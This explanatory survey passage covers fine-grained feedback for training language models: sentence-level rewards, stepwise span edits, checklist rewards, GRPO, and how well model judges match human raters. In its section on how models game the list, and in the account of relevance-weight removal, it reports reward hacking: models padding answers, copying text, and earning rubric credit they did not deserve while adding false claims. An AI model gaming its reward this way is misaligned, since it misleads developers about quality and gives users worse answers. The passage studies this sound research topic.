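Rewarding each sentence as soon as the model finishes it narrows the search. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this with three reward models, one for each type of error. At the end of each piece of text, a reward model scores the piece, and the system multiplies the score by a weight for that type of error. The system also subtracts RLHF's usual penalty for drift at every token. The reward at token t is

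r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ [t ends piece j] × wₖ × Rₖ(j) − β × log(P_new / P_old)

Here k is the type of error and j is the piece of text. The bracket equals 1 if token t is the last one in piece j and 0 otherwise. Rₖ(j) is the piece's score for error type k, and wₖ is the weight on that score. P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the current model and the original model give to the token, and β sets the size of the penalty.

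One reward model checked each sub-sentence, usually the text between two commas, for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Another checked each sentence for false or unsupported facts. Both returned +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The third scored the completeness of the whole answer, with no fixed limits on the score. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

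Here is an invented answer: "Heat can ease back pain. Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. See a doctor if your legs go numb." It has no commas, so each sentence is also one sub-sentence. This example assumes the answer gets −0.5 for completeness and omits the penalty for drift.

| Reward after | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | | 0.80 |
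| Sentence 2 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × (−1) | | −0.20 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.3 × (−0.5) | 0.65 |

The rewards add up to 1.25, but that total alone, given at the end, would not identify the false claim about ibuprofen. With separate rewards, the second sentence gets −0.20 instead of the 0.80 a true sentence would have received, and training can use that difference immediately.

The formula also lets the model make up for most of the lost point by adding one more harmless sentence. Even a true but irrelevant sentence adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the reward, so the formula encourages padding. The results are consistent with this. When Wu and colleagues reduced the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 tokens to 110. When they removed the relevance model altogether, answers reached 179 tokens, and the model copied a lot of text from its sources.

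### What sentence rewards achieved

Wu and colleagues first tested sentence-by-sentence rewards on toxic language. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue web text that tends to provoke offensive replies. The rewards came from Perspective, a program that estimates toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. One version got a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

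If s₀ is the toxicity score at the start and s₃ is the score after three sentences, the sentence rewards add up to

(s₀ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) = s₀ − s₃

The single reward is 1 − s₃. Since s₀ doesn't depend on what the model writes, the two totals differ only by a constant, and what matters is when the model gets the reward. This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of credit assignment.

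The researchers generated four continuations of each prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged those scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with one reward for the whole continuation, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. The two training runs used different settings, including a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model in the run with sentence rewards. A weaker penalty usually makes text less toxic but also less fluent. The model trained with sentence rewards was the more fluent of the two, so the settings probably don't explain its lower toxicity.

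These figures show the value of frequent rewards but not of detailed human annotation, because no one marked any sentences. Perspective provided both the rewards and the final scores. The continuations were also at most 48 tokens long, so each contained only a few sentences.

In a second experiment, an older model, T5, answered questions using supporting passages from Wikipedia, and this time crowdworkers marked the three types of error in its answers. The same workers also compared answers in pairs. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the marked errors and another with ordinary RLHF on the comparisons. They then had workers evaluate both models on 200 new questions.

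| Quality | Detailed feedback better | Tie | Plain preferences better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The model trained on detailed feedback also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Training on plain preferences reduced factual errors too, but the model then wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text than it had before training.

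The overall result is weak, because a gap of 61 wins to 49 could easily arise by chance. But the other model had been trained on overall quality, so matching it there is respectable. The results for separate errors are clearer but less neutral, because the evaluation counted the same types of error that the detailed rewards had penalised. The experiment also changed both the number of error types and the timing of the rewards. Testing a model trained with three reward models that all gave their scores at the end of each output would have separated the two effects.

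Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. In that time, a worker giving detailed feedback marked and corrected one answer, while a worker giving coarse feedback compared four. A program also used the corrections to build the training data for the completeness model, so some of the benefit of detailed feedback may have come from the corrections.

Two workers agreed about relevance on 83% of sub-sentences, about facts on 92% of sentences and about completeness on 85% of answers. About half the sub-sentences in the training data had a relevance error and 75% of answers were incomplete, which would put kappa at roughly 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for completeness. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed less when they compared whole answers. The reward models differed in a similar way. The completeness model picked the right answer from a pair 70.9% of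 the time, while the overall preference model did so 57.2% of the time, not much better than guessing. But a fixed rule had produced the completeness pairs, and a model can probably learn a rule more easily than the preferences of 15 workers.

### Rewriting what people dislike

Marked spans can also guide revisions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators pairs of long answers about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer. In 277 answers, they marked 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones.

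Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one by one from left to right. An answer with five disliked passages produced a sequence of six versions, and the researchers trained the model to prefer each version to the one before. This is another way to assign credit. If one version of Answer A calls ibuprofen safe and the next warns against it, with the other nine sentences unchanged, the model can learn only the correction from the pair.

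Annotators spent an average of 455 seconds on each pair of answers when they gave detailed feedback, and 419 seconds when they only chose between the two. The detail added only 9% to the time, presumably because annotators spent most of it reading.

The researchers compared the trained models using Elo ratings, which come from chess and work much like Bradley-Terry strengths. A model rated 169 points above another should win about 73% of comparisons between the two.

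| Training data | Elo from human judges | Elo from an automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fully rewritten answers as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Plain preferences between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer against its first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer against its full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
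| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The two kinds of judge ranked the main methods in the same order. The human ratings rest on only 263 comparisons among seven models, or about 13 for each pair of models. The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and plain preferences could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The 22-point gap between stepwise edits and full rewrites could easily be due to chance, so the extra detail in the chain of edits may add nothing. Training on the reduced set of pairs worked almost as well as training on the full set.

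It's harder to say how much of the gain came from the human marks. A plain preference can only favour an answer that the model has already written, while a rewrite adds a new and often better one. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test rewrites that the model made without human feedback, so we don't know whether those would have worked equally well and made the marked spans unnecessary.

The comparison was also uneven because every method that used rewrites started from a model first trained to imitate the fully rewritten answers, while the plain-preference model skipped that stage. Imitation alone didn't help (1377 against 1383), so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap, but it could have prepared the model for the next stage. The researchers also caution that the method may not help much larger models.

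Annotators rarely marked the same spans, although they agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). As with translators' error marks, they may have noticed different problems rather than disagreed. The training result somewhat supports this explanation, because marks that were mostly noise would have guided revision poorly. But Llama was given the source document and might have improved a passage even if nothing was wrong with it.

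### Scoring more qualities

Detailed feedback did worse than coarse feedback in an experiment on generated images. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 images that people had rated from 1 to 4. One reward model learned to predict the average human rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted, photorealistic or funny, or showed the objects in the request, and then used a simple formula to combine them into a predicted rating.

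The coarse reward model predicted the ratings of new images better than the detailed one did, and it needed fewer labels. The two were about equal when the researchers used them to select images. People preferred the coarse model's selection 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

Collins and colleagues suspected that they had chosen the wrong attributes, so they repeated the comparison with a "good" image defined by a rule based on three attributes. This way, they knew which attributes were the right ones. Reward models that learned those three now beat the coarse model. Adding the other attributes hardly helped, and a model that learned only the other attributes did far worse than the coarse one. The detailed model's formula uses only the listed attributes, so it can't account for anything else people care about. The coarse model can still learn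 this from the ratings.

However, the attribute scores came from another AI model, which Collins and colleagues note may not have judged images as people do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against detailed human feedback. It also tested extra dimensions of feedback, and no one marked which part of an image was wrong. The study also timed people as they compared images on each attribute. The eight questions about image quality took a total of 186 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for one overall choice. About 99% of the answers about which image was funnier were "unsure".

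*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) more directly separates the effect of adding dimensions from the effect of using smaller units. The researchers had language models give four kinds of feedback on the same large collection of summaries, then trained copies of Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs from each kind. Human evaluators judged the trained models' summaries by the share of faithful sentences, the share of key facts covered and the share of sentences that contained a key fact.

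| Feedback used in training | Faithful | Complete | Concise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 | 0.774 |
| One score from 1 to 5, small rating model | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 | 0.787 |
| One score from 1 to 5, large rating model | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 | 0.820 |
| Three scores from 1 to 5, large rating model | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Checks of each sentence and key fact, large rating model | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 | 0.879 |

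Replacing one score with three did not change the average, but replacing the three scores with checks of individual sentences and facts raised it by 0.06, more than using a better rating model did.

The mix of rejected summaries in the training pairs may explain this result. The collection included summaries by older programs and by modern language models, and nearly all the modern ones scored 4 or 5 on the 1-to-5 scales. As a result, when the pairs were based on the three scores, 81% of the rejected summaries came from the older programs. Llama already wrote better than those programs, so it had little to learn from these pairs. When the pairs were based on the finer checks, 69% of the rejected summaries came from modern models, and the pairs showed differences that Llama could still learn from.

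This is good evidence that the format of feedback can matter in training, but the checks changed the rating scale as well as the unit being judged. They produced percentages, which can separate two summaries that would both get a 4. The human evaluators also used the same kinds of check as the most detailed feedback, which gave that version an advantage. Collecting this much feedback from human annotators would be very expensive. The researchers cite an earlier project that spent more than $30,000 on detailed human feedback for 2,025 summaries.

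### Checklists as rewards

Since 2025, much of the work on detailed rewards has used checklists, or rubrics. A language model checks each answer against criteria written for that request, and the weighted result becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) divides criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus common pitfalls. Missing an essential item, such as a safety check, is supposed to make the whole answer invalid.

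*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares this approach with reward models that return a single score. The researchers had a large language model write checklists for 130,000 real requests, weight each item, and score pairs of answers on every item. A small program checked items that language models often get wrong, such as "contains three commas". The researchers used the weighted averages to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. For comparison, they trained other copies with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with overall scores from the same large model. Higher scores are better on all five tests.

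| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Overall score, same judge | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved on the original model in every test. It did best on the first three, which measure whether a model follows specific instructions and are much like checklists themselves. Skywork did better on the last two, which use general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was large, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

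The most informative comparison is between the last two columns, because the same model judged both with almost the same instructions. The checklist scored higher on all five benchmarks. The small checking programs accounted for some of this advantage, but without them the checklist still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the overall score. Asking a judge specific questions therefore seems to produce better training data than asking for a general impression, at least when the judge is a language model.

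The checklists predicted which answer people prefer less accurately than the two reward models did. On the safety portion of a standard test, they picked the preferred answer in 71% of pairs, compared with 93% for Skywork. Yet training on the checklists often produced the better model. A reward that agrees well with people's choices on a fixed set of answers isn't necessarily the best one to train on, because training produces new answers that the test didn't cover.

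Checklist rewards are also coarser than they look. The system adds up all the items and usually gives the model one number for the whole answer. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer's reward becomes

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training then applies that number to every token in the answer. A checklist can identify the dangerous claim about ibuprofen, but training still makes all ten sentences of Answer A less likely. Chen and colleagues describe newer methods that link each criterion to the reasoning step or the words that satisfied it. These methods would combine a checklist with the kind of credit assignment that Wu and colleagues tested.

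GRPO's formula gives longer scales an advantage that they don't have with human raters. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that group. With a yes-or-no reward and eight answers, each with probability p of success, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. For a hard request with p = 0.1, it happens in 43% of groups.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) compared a yes-or-no reward with a graded one for training a small model to rewrite search queries. The yes-or-no reward produced a usable difference in only 6.5% of groups. The graded reward, which combined search results with a rubric based on experts' judgements of about 100 examples, did so in 44%. The model trained with the graded reward found relevant passages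 up to 6% more often than the one trained with the yes-or-no reward.

The new reward added expert criteria as well as more steps, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps. It also provides little evidence about long answers, because a search query is a single line. Finer rewards also risk amplifying noise, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences between scores. If seven answers get 0.80 and the eighth gets 0.81, the eighth receives the same push as if the seven had scored 0 and the eighth 1. A finer scale produces a signal more often, but some of that signal may be noise in the judge's scores.

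### How models game the list

A model trained on a checklist can learn to satisfy the checklist without writing a good answer. In early runs of the checklist study, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added one criterion to every checklist, that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information and in a suitable tone.

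Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model in medicine and science with rubric rewards from either a weak judge or a strong one. Three leading language models then checked the judge's decisions. With the weak judge, the share of newly awarded criteria that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve, often for meeting only half of a criterion. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

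Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The researchers had the three leading models compare the medical model's answers before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when they had the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, their ratings changed by these average amounts, on scales from 1 to 7:

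| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics contained. About 90% of the total weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9% depended on whether statements were true or whether the answer avoided something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

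This pattern makes sense because checklist authors can list what a good answer should include far more easily than everything that could go wrong. OpenAI's HealthBench has the same imbalance to a lesser degree, with 76% of the weight on things to include.

Only language models judged the answers in the main comparison, so it shows a conflict between two ways of using the same models. The evidence for the explanation is also only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more negative criteria to see whether the decline stopped. Still, Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they removed their relevance model and the answers grew longer with copied text. In both cases, the answers got worse on a quality that the reward covered badly or not at all.

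*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with a random part of the checklist missing at each step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed checklist. To detect gaming, the paper scores the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, then tracks the gap between their scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts. Neither approach guarantees that the checklist covers every serious error.

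Another option is to reward the model for making fewer mistakes instead of satisfying more criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 method in which a judge counts the errors in each answer, much as MQM raters do with translations. The judge can penalise the sentence about ibuprofen even if nobody wrote a criterion for it, as long as it detects the error.

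## When language models do the rating

Detailed feedback is expensive mainly because people take a long time to give it. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having one professional expert per segment mark every error in 10,000 translated segments costs about $48,920. A language model can mark errors in the same segments for $20 to $385. If its marks were as good as an expert's, developers would have little reason to collect only coarse ratings such as a thumbs-up.

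Many researchers now use language models to rate generated text. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026). The share that used language models as judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a model judge against human judgments. Yang and colleagues also say that model judges follow people's views of overall quality but agree with them much less on separate criteria such as fluency.

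Human feedback is still the standard for these checks, so its format matters even when a model does most of the rating. Developers also have to choose a format for the model's ratings, and a format that works for people may not work for the model.

### People and models on the same three scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six collections, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the scales in random order, with about a week or more between sessions.

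| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Agreement between people and models | Average gap between people and models (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations. Those in the first two columns are high partly because they describe a panel's average rating. On the 0-to-5 scale, they imply a reliability of about 0.65 for a single person and 0.74 for a single model.

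People and models agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale. The 0-to-5 scale's lead over the 0-to-100 scale is tiny and may be due to chance, since with 150 items a figure near 0.85 could easily be off by 0.04 in either direction. The dip at 0 to 10 is also odd, because if a wider range steadily helped or hurt agreement, the 0-to-10 result should fall between the other two.

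One or two male students may have caused the dip by using the 0-to-10 scale differently. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, then rose to 0.898 on the 0-to-100 scale. Agreement among the six women hardly changed (0.933, 0.932 and 0.920). Li and colleagues reran two of the models with different amounts of randomness, and the 0-to-5 scale came first or tied for first in six of eight runs. But they compared every run with the same human scores, so the reruns can't rule out this explanation.

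The experiment also doesn't test how many categories a scale should have, because it changed only the range of the numbers and let every rater use fractions. A rater who uses one decimal place has 51 possible scores between 0 and 5, far more than the 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10. The result is therefore no evidence that a six-point scale is better than a slider.

The type of text mattered much more than the scale.

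| Items | People and models, 0 to 5 | People and models, 0 to 10 | People and models, 0 to 100 | Among people, 0 to 5 | Among models, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity of remarks | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Moral choices | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| News summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
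| Truth of short answers | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Chatbot answers to general requests | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The 0-to-10 scale did best for chatbot answers and the 0-to-100 scale did best for sentence similarity. But each row has only 25 items, so the true value behind a figure like 0.52 could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.76. That range is too wide to justify using this table to pick a scale for a particular task.

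The last two columns show a clearer difference. On summaries and chatbot answers, the items most like long outputs, people agreed well with one another but models did not. This is partly because the human panel was twice as large, but doubling the number of models would raise their figure for summaries only from 0.57 to about 0.73. For chatbot answers, the average gap between the two panels' scores was under 9% of the scale, the smallest for any collection. The models gave roughly the right scores overall but were poor at telling better answers from worse ones.

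### Does a model need more points?

Two studies from October 2026 varied the scale's resolution more directly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. They compared each rating with the average rating from 10 or 15 people who had used a seven-point scale. The table shows the models' average error, converted to points on that scale.

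| Scale the model used | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Rounding explains almost all of the finer scales' advantage over the 1-to-7 scale. The human averages usually fall between whole numbers, so even a perfect model would miss them by up to half a point if it had to answer with a whole number. Rounding to whole numbers adds a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the errors on the finer scales follow a normal distribution, adding this variance gives expected errors on the 1-to-7 scale of 0.40 for sentiment and 0.60 for toxicity, close to the 0.41 and 0.61 in the table.

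Averaging several people's ratings makes up for some of the rounding because people are inconsistent. The models in this study agreed too closely for averaging to help much (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.96 for toxicity). Extra scale points therefore help more when a model does the rating than when a person does, at least for single sentences. But the gain is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and it would probably matter less for long answers, where models are less consistent.

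In the other study, scales with more points sometimes gave worse results. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score film reviews for sentiment, online comments for toxicity and news sentences for political leaning. They used 16 scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Some allowed only whole numbers, and some were centred on zero. Changing one of these features shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved about 20% of texts to a different third of the scale (low, middle or high).

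For sentiment, three-point whole-number scales gave the lowest rank correlations with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 for other scales). For political leaning, the average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for left, centre and right) on whole-number scales fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21.

The human labels help explain why the two tasks gave opposite results. Each film review's label is the average of 20 people's ratings, so the labels distinguish between many reviews that get the same score on a three-point scale. The political labels have only three values, so Jo and colleagues divided every scale into equal thirds to compare the models' scores with them. On a scale from −10 to 10, a model can give a mildly left-wing sentence −3, which falls in the middle third and counts as centre. On a scale from −1 to 1, it can only give that sentence −1 or 0,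 and −1 counts as left.

The models put 44% to 67% of the sentences in the middle, depending on the scale, while only 19% of the labels were "centre". The labels also describe the news outlet that published each sentence, so a neutral sentence from a left-leaning outlet counts as left. The drop from 0.58 to 0.48 may therefore be due more to the cut-offs and the labels than to the models' judgement.

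How fine a rating scale should be depends on how the ratings will be used. Ranking a thousand reviews requires enough points to distinguish them. Checking whether an answer contains a dangerous claim about ibuprofen requires only a yes or no, and a score from 0 to 100 would add the problem of choosing a cutoff.

### Negative numbers and longer instructions

Both studies found that models overrate toxicity on scales centred on zero. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that models using the −3-to-3 scale rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. In the study by Jo and colleagues, models placed 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third of continuous scales centred on zero, compared with 12% to 22% on continuous scales without negative numbers. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although it was the middle of the scale.

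Negative numbers on a rating scale affect people too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was labeled −5 to 5 than when it was labeled 0 to 10. This is one finding about human raters that does seem to carry over to models.

More detailed instructions had mixed effects. Jo and colleagues used a rubric that had models score several dimensions before giving a final score. It didn't make the scores less sensitive to the scale, and it lowered the average macro-F1 for political leaning from 0.56 to 0.51. In the other study, the longest instructions explained the points on the scale and gave worked examples. They raised agreement with people on toxicity from 0.91 to 0.94, mostly by reducing the problem with the centred scale. Explaining the scale may therefore help more than adding dimensions, though the two studies measured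 different things.

No single model was best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten models under 12 combinations of scale and instructions, and GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity rankings but ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models cut the average deviation from human scores by more than a third.

### Models as error markers

Marking errors is the most expensive format when people do the rating, so models could save the most money there. The evidence conflicts on whether models mark errors well enough.

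*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, by researchers at Apple, tested four models on translations that people had already marked using MQM or ESA. The table gives F1 scores for pairs of human annotations and for model annotations paired with human ones.

| Measure | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| MQM: any overlap between marks | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
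| MQM: major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| MQM: minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| ESA: any overlap between marks | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| ESA: overlapping characters | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |

People agreed more with one another than with the models on most types of error. The best models matched people on mistranslations and grammar, but every model did much worse on minor errors, which matter more as translations improve. At least 80% of the positions the models gave for their marks didn't match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the words instead.

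The most serious failure involved Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions required a score of zero for those. People followed the instructions, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate.

Popov and colleagues, who include some of RATE's developers, report a much better result for a system called ORBIT. In its strongest version, three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) mark errors separately, and Claude then merges their reports. The researchers tested it on 600 English-to-Russian translations that three professional experts had marked using RATE. They compared ORBIT with two of the experts, then compared the third expert with the same two.

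| Rater | Span F1 | Share of experts' errors found | Share of marks that experts confirmed | Pairs of translations ranked correctly | Cost per 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 45.5 | 46.8% | 44.3% | 75.3% | $48,920 |
| In-house rater | 42.8 | 39.3% | 47.1% | 68.0% | $6,500 |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.4 only | 48.7 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 67.0% | $85 |
| ORBIT, three models | 52.1 | 60.3% | 45.8% | 69.3% | $1,720 |

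ORBIT costs about a twentieth as much as an expert according to the paper's summary, and closer to 1/28 as much according to the figures in the table. It found more of the errors that experts had marked than another expert did. However, it was worse at using errors and their severity to decide which of two translations was better. It matched the experts when it ranked translations by separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

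### Why the two results differ

The models and their instructions explain much of the difference. The Apple study used older models, gave them no examples and mostly turned off their step-by-step reasoning. On the Russian data, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.8 with instructions adapted from MQM, well below the expert's 45.5. It reached 48.7 with ORBIT's instructions and two worked examples, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 24.6 with the same instructions and examples.

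The Apple researchers report that examples didn't help their models, which may be due to the quality of the examples. Popov and colleagues found that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, had a lower F1 with examples from WMT's ESA data than with no examples (37.0 against 39.3). ORBIT's examples came from experts who had discussed their disagreements and agreed on a shared set of marks.

A model's score also depends on the human labels it is compared with. RATE experts marked more than five errors per segment, so a model that marks many errors has many chances to match one. WMT's ESA raters marked far fewer. When Popov and colleagues tested ORBIT on ESA data for three other language pairs, only 9% to 23% of its marks matched the human labels, and it had a higher F1 than a second human rater for only one pair. But ORBIT's advantage is not limited to RATE labels. On the WMT MQM data that the Apple researchers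 also used, it beat a second human rater by 39.7 to 35.7 for English to German and 49.9 to 42.9 for Chinese to English.

The way researchers match marks can also reverse the result. ORBIT's main measure counts two marks as a full match if they share at least one character. If an expert marks "bleedings" and a model marks "It can cause bleedings", the model gets full credit, even though only 9 of the 22 characters it marked overlap with the expert's mark. Under a stricter measure that gives partial credit, the model's precision for this error would be 41%.

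When Popov and colleagues used the stricter measure, the expert's F1 fell to about 40. The single-model versions of ORBIT that used Claude and Gemini, which had scored above the expert, fell to 36.8 and 39.6. Models tend to mark longer stretches of text. This hardly matters to a translator who only needs to know which sentence to check, but it matters a good deal when a training method penalises every marked word.

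### What agreement can't show

A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another. The Apple researchers found this for most of their models on translations between two languages other than English. This happened mainly because the human annotators agreed so little, and the researchers warn that it doesn't make a model a suitable replacement for them.

Noise in human ratings lowers a model's correlation with them, even when the model rates well. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus random noise, and two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.4. Each rater's correlation with true quality is then √0.4, or 0.63, so even a perfect model would have a correlation of only 0.63 with either rater. A model with a correlation of 0.5 with each rater would look mediocre, but its correlation with true quality would be 0.5 / 0.63, or 0.79, which is higher than either rater's.

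Agreement with human ratings shows that a model rates accurately only if the model and the people make unrelated mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed errors in authoritative-sounding answers. A model that missed the same errors would agree with them closely, and a model that caught those errors would seem less accurate.

The same uncertainty affects ORBIT's marks. 54% of them had no match in an expert's labels, but neither did 56% of another expert's marks. Some of the unmatched marks are probably real errors, since even professional translators miss many errors on a first reading. Others are probably false alarms, and F1 counts both as mistakes. When one group of experts reviewed ORBIT's reports on texts they had already marked, their marks rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment. They may have recognised errors they had missed, or they may have accepted doubtful ones because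 of the reports.

Labels that come partly from models have a related problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had models judge whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, given the right answer, and report an average accuracy of 96.5%. For 553 of the questions, the verdict treated as correct was whatever at least 90% of the model judges had decided, even if they had all made the same mistake.

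Models can still help researchers find bad labels. For translations into Hindi and Thai, the two rounds of human scores in the Apple study showed almost no agreement or negative agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores matched one round far better than the other. That is a good reason to check the round that matched less, though it doesn't prove that the other round was right. Planted errors, like the false clauses that Krishna and colleagues gave their raters, are a better test because researchers know the right answer before anyone rates the text.
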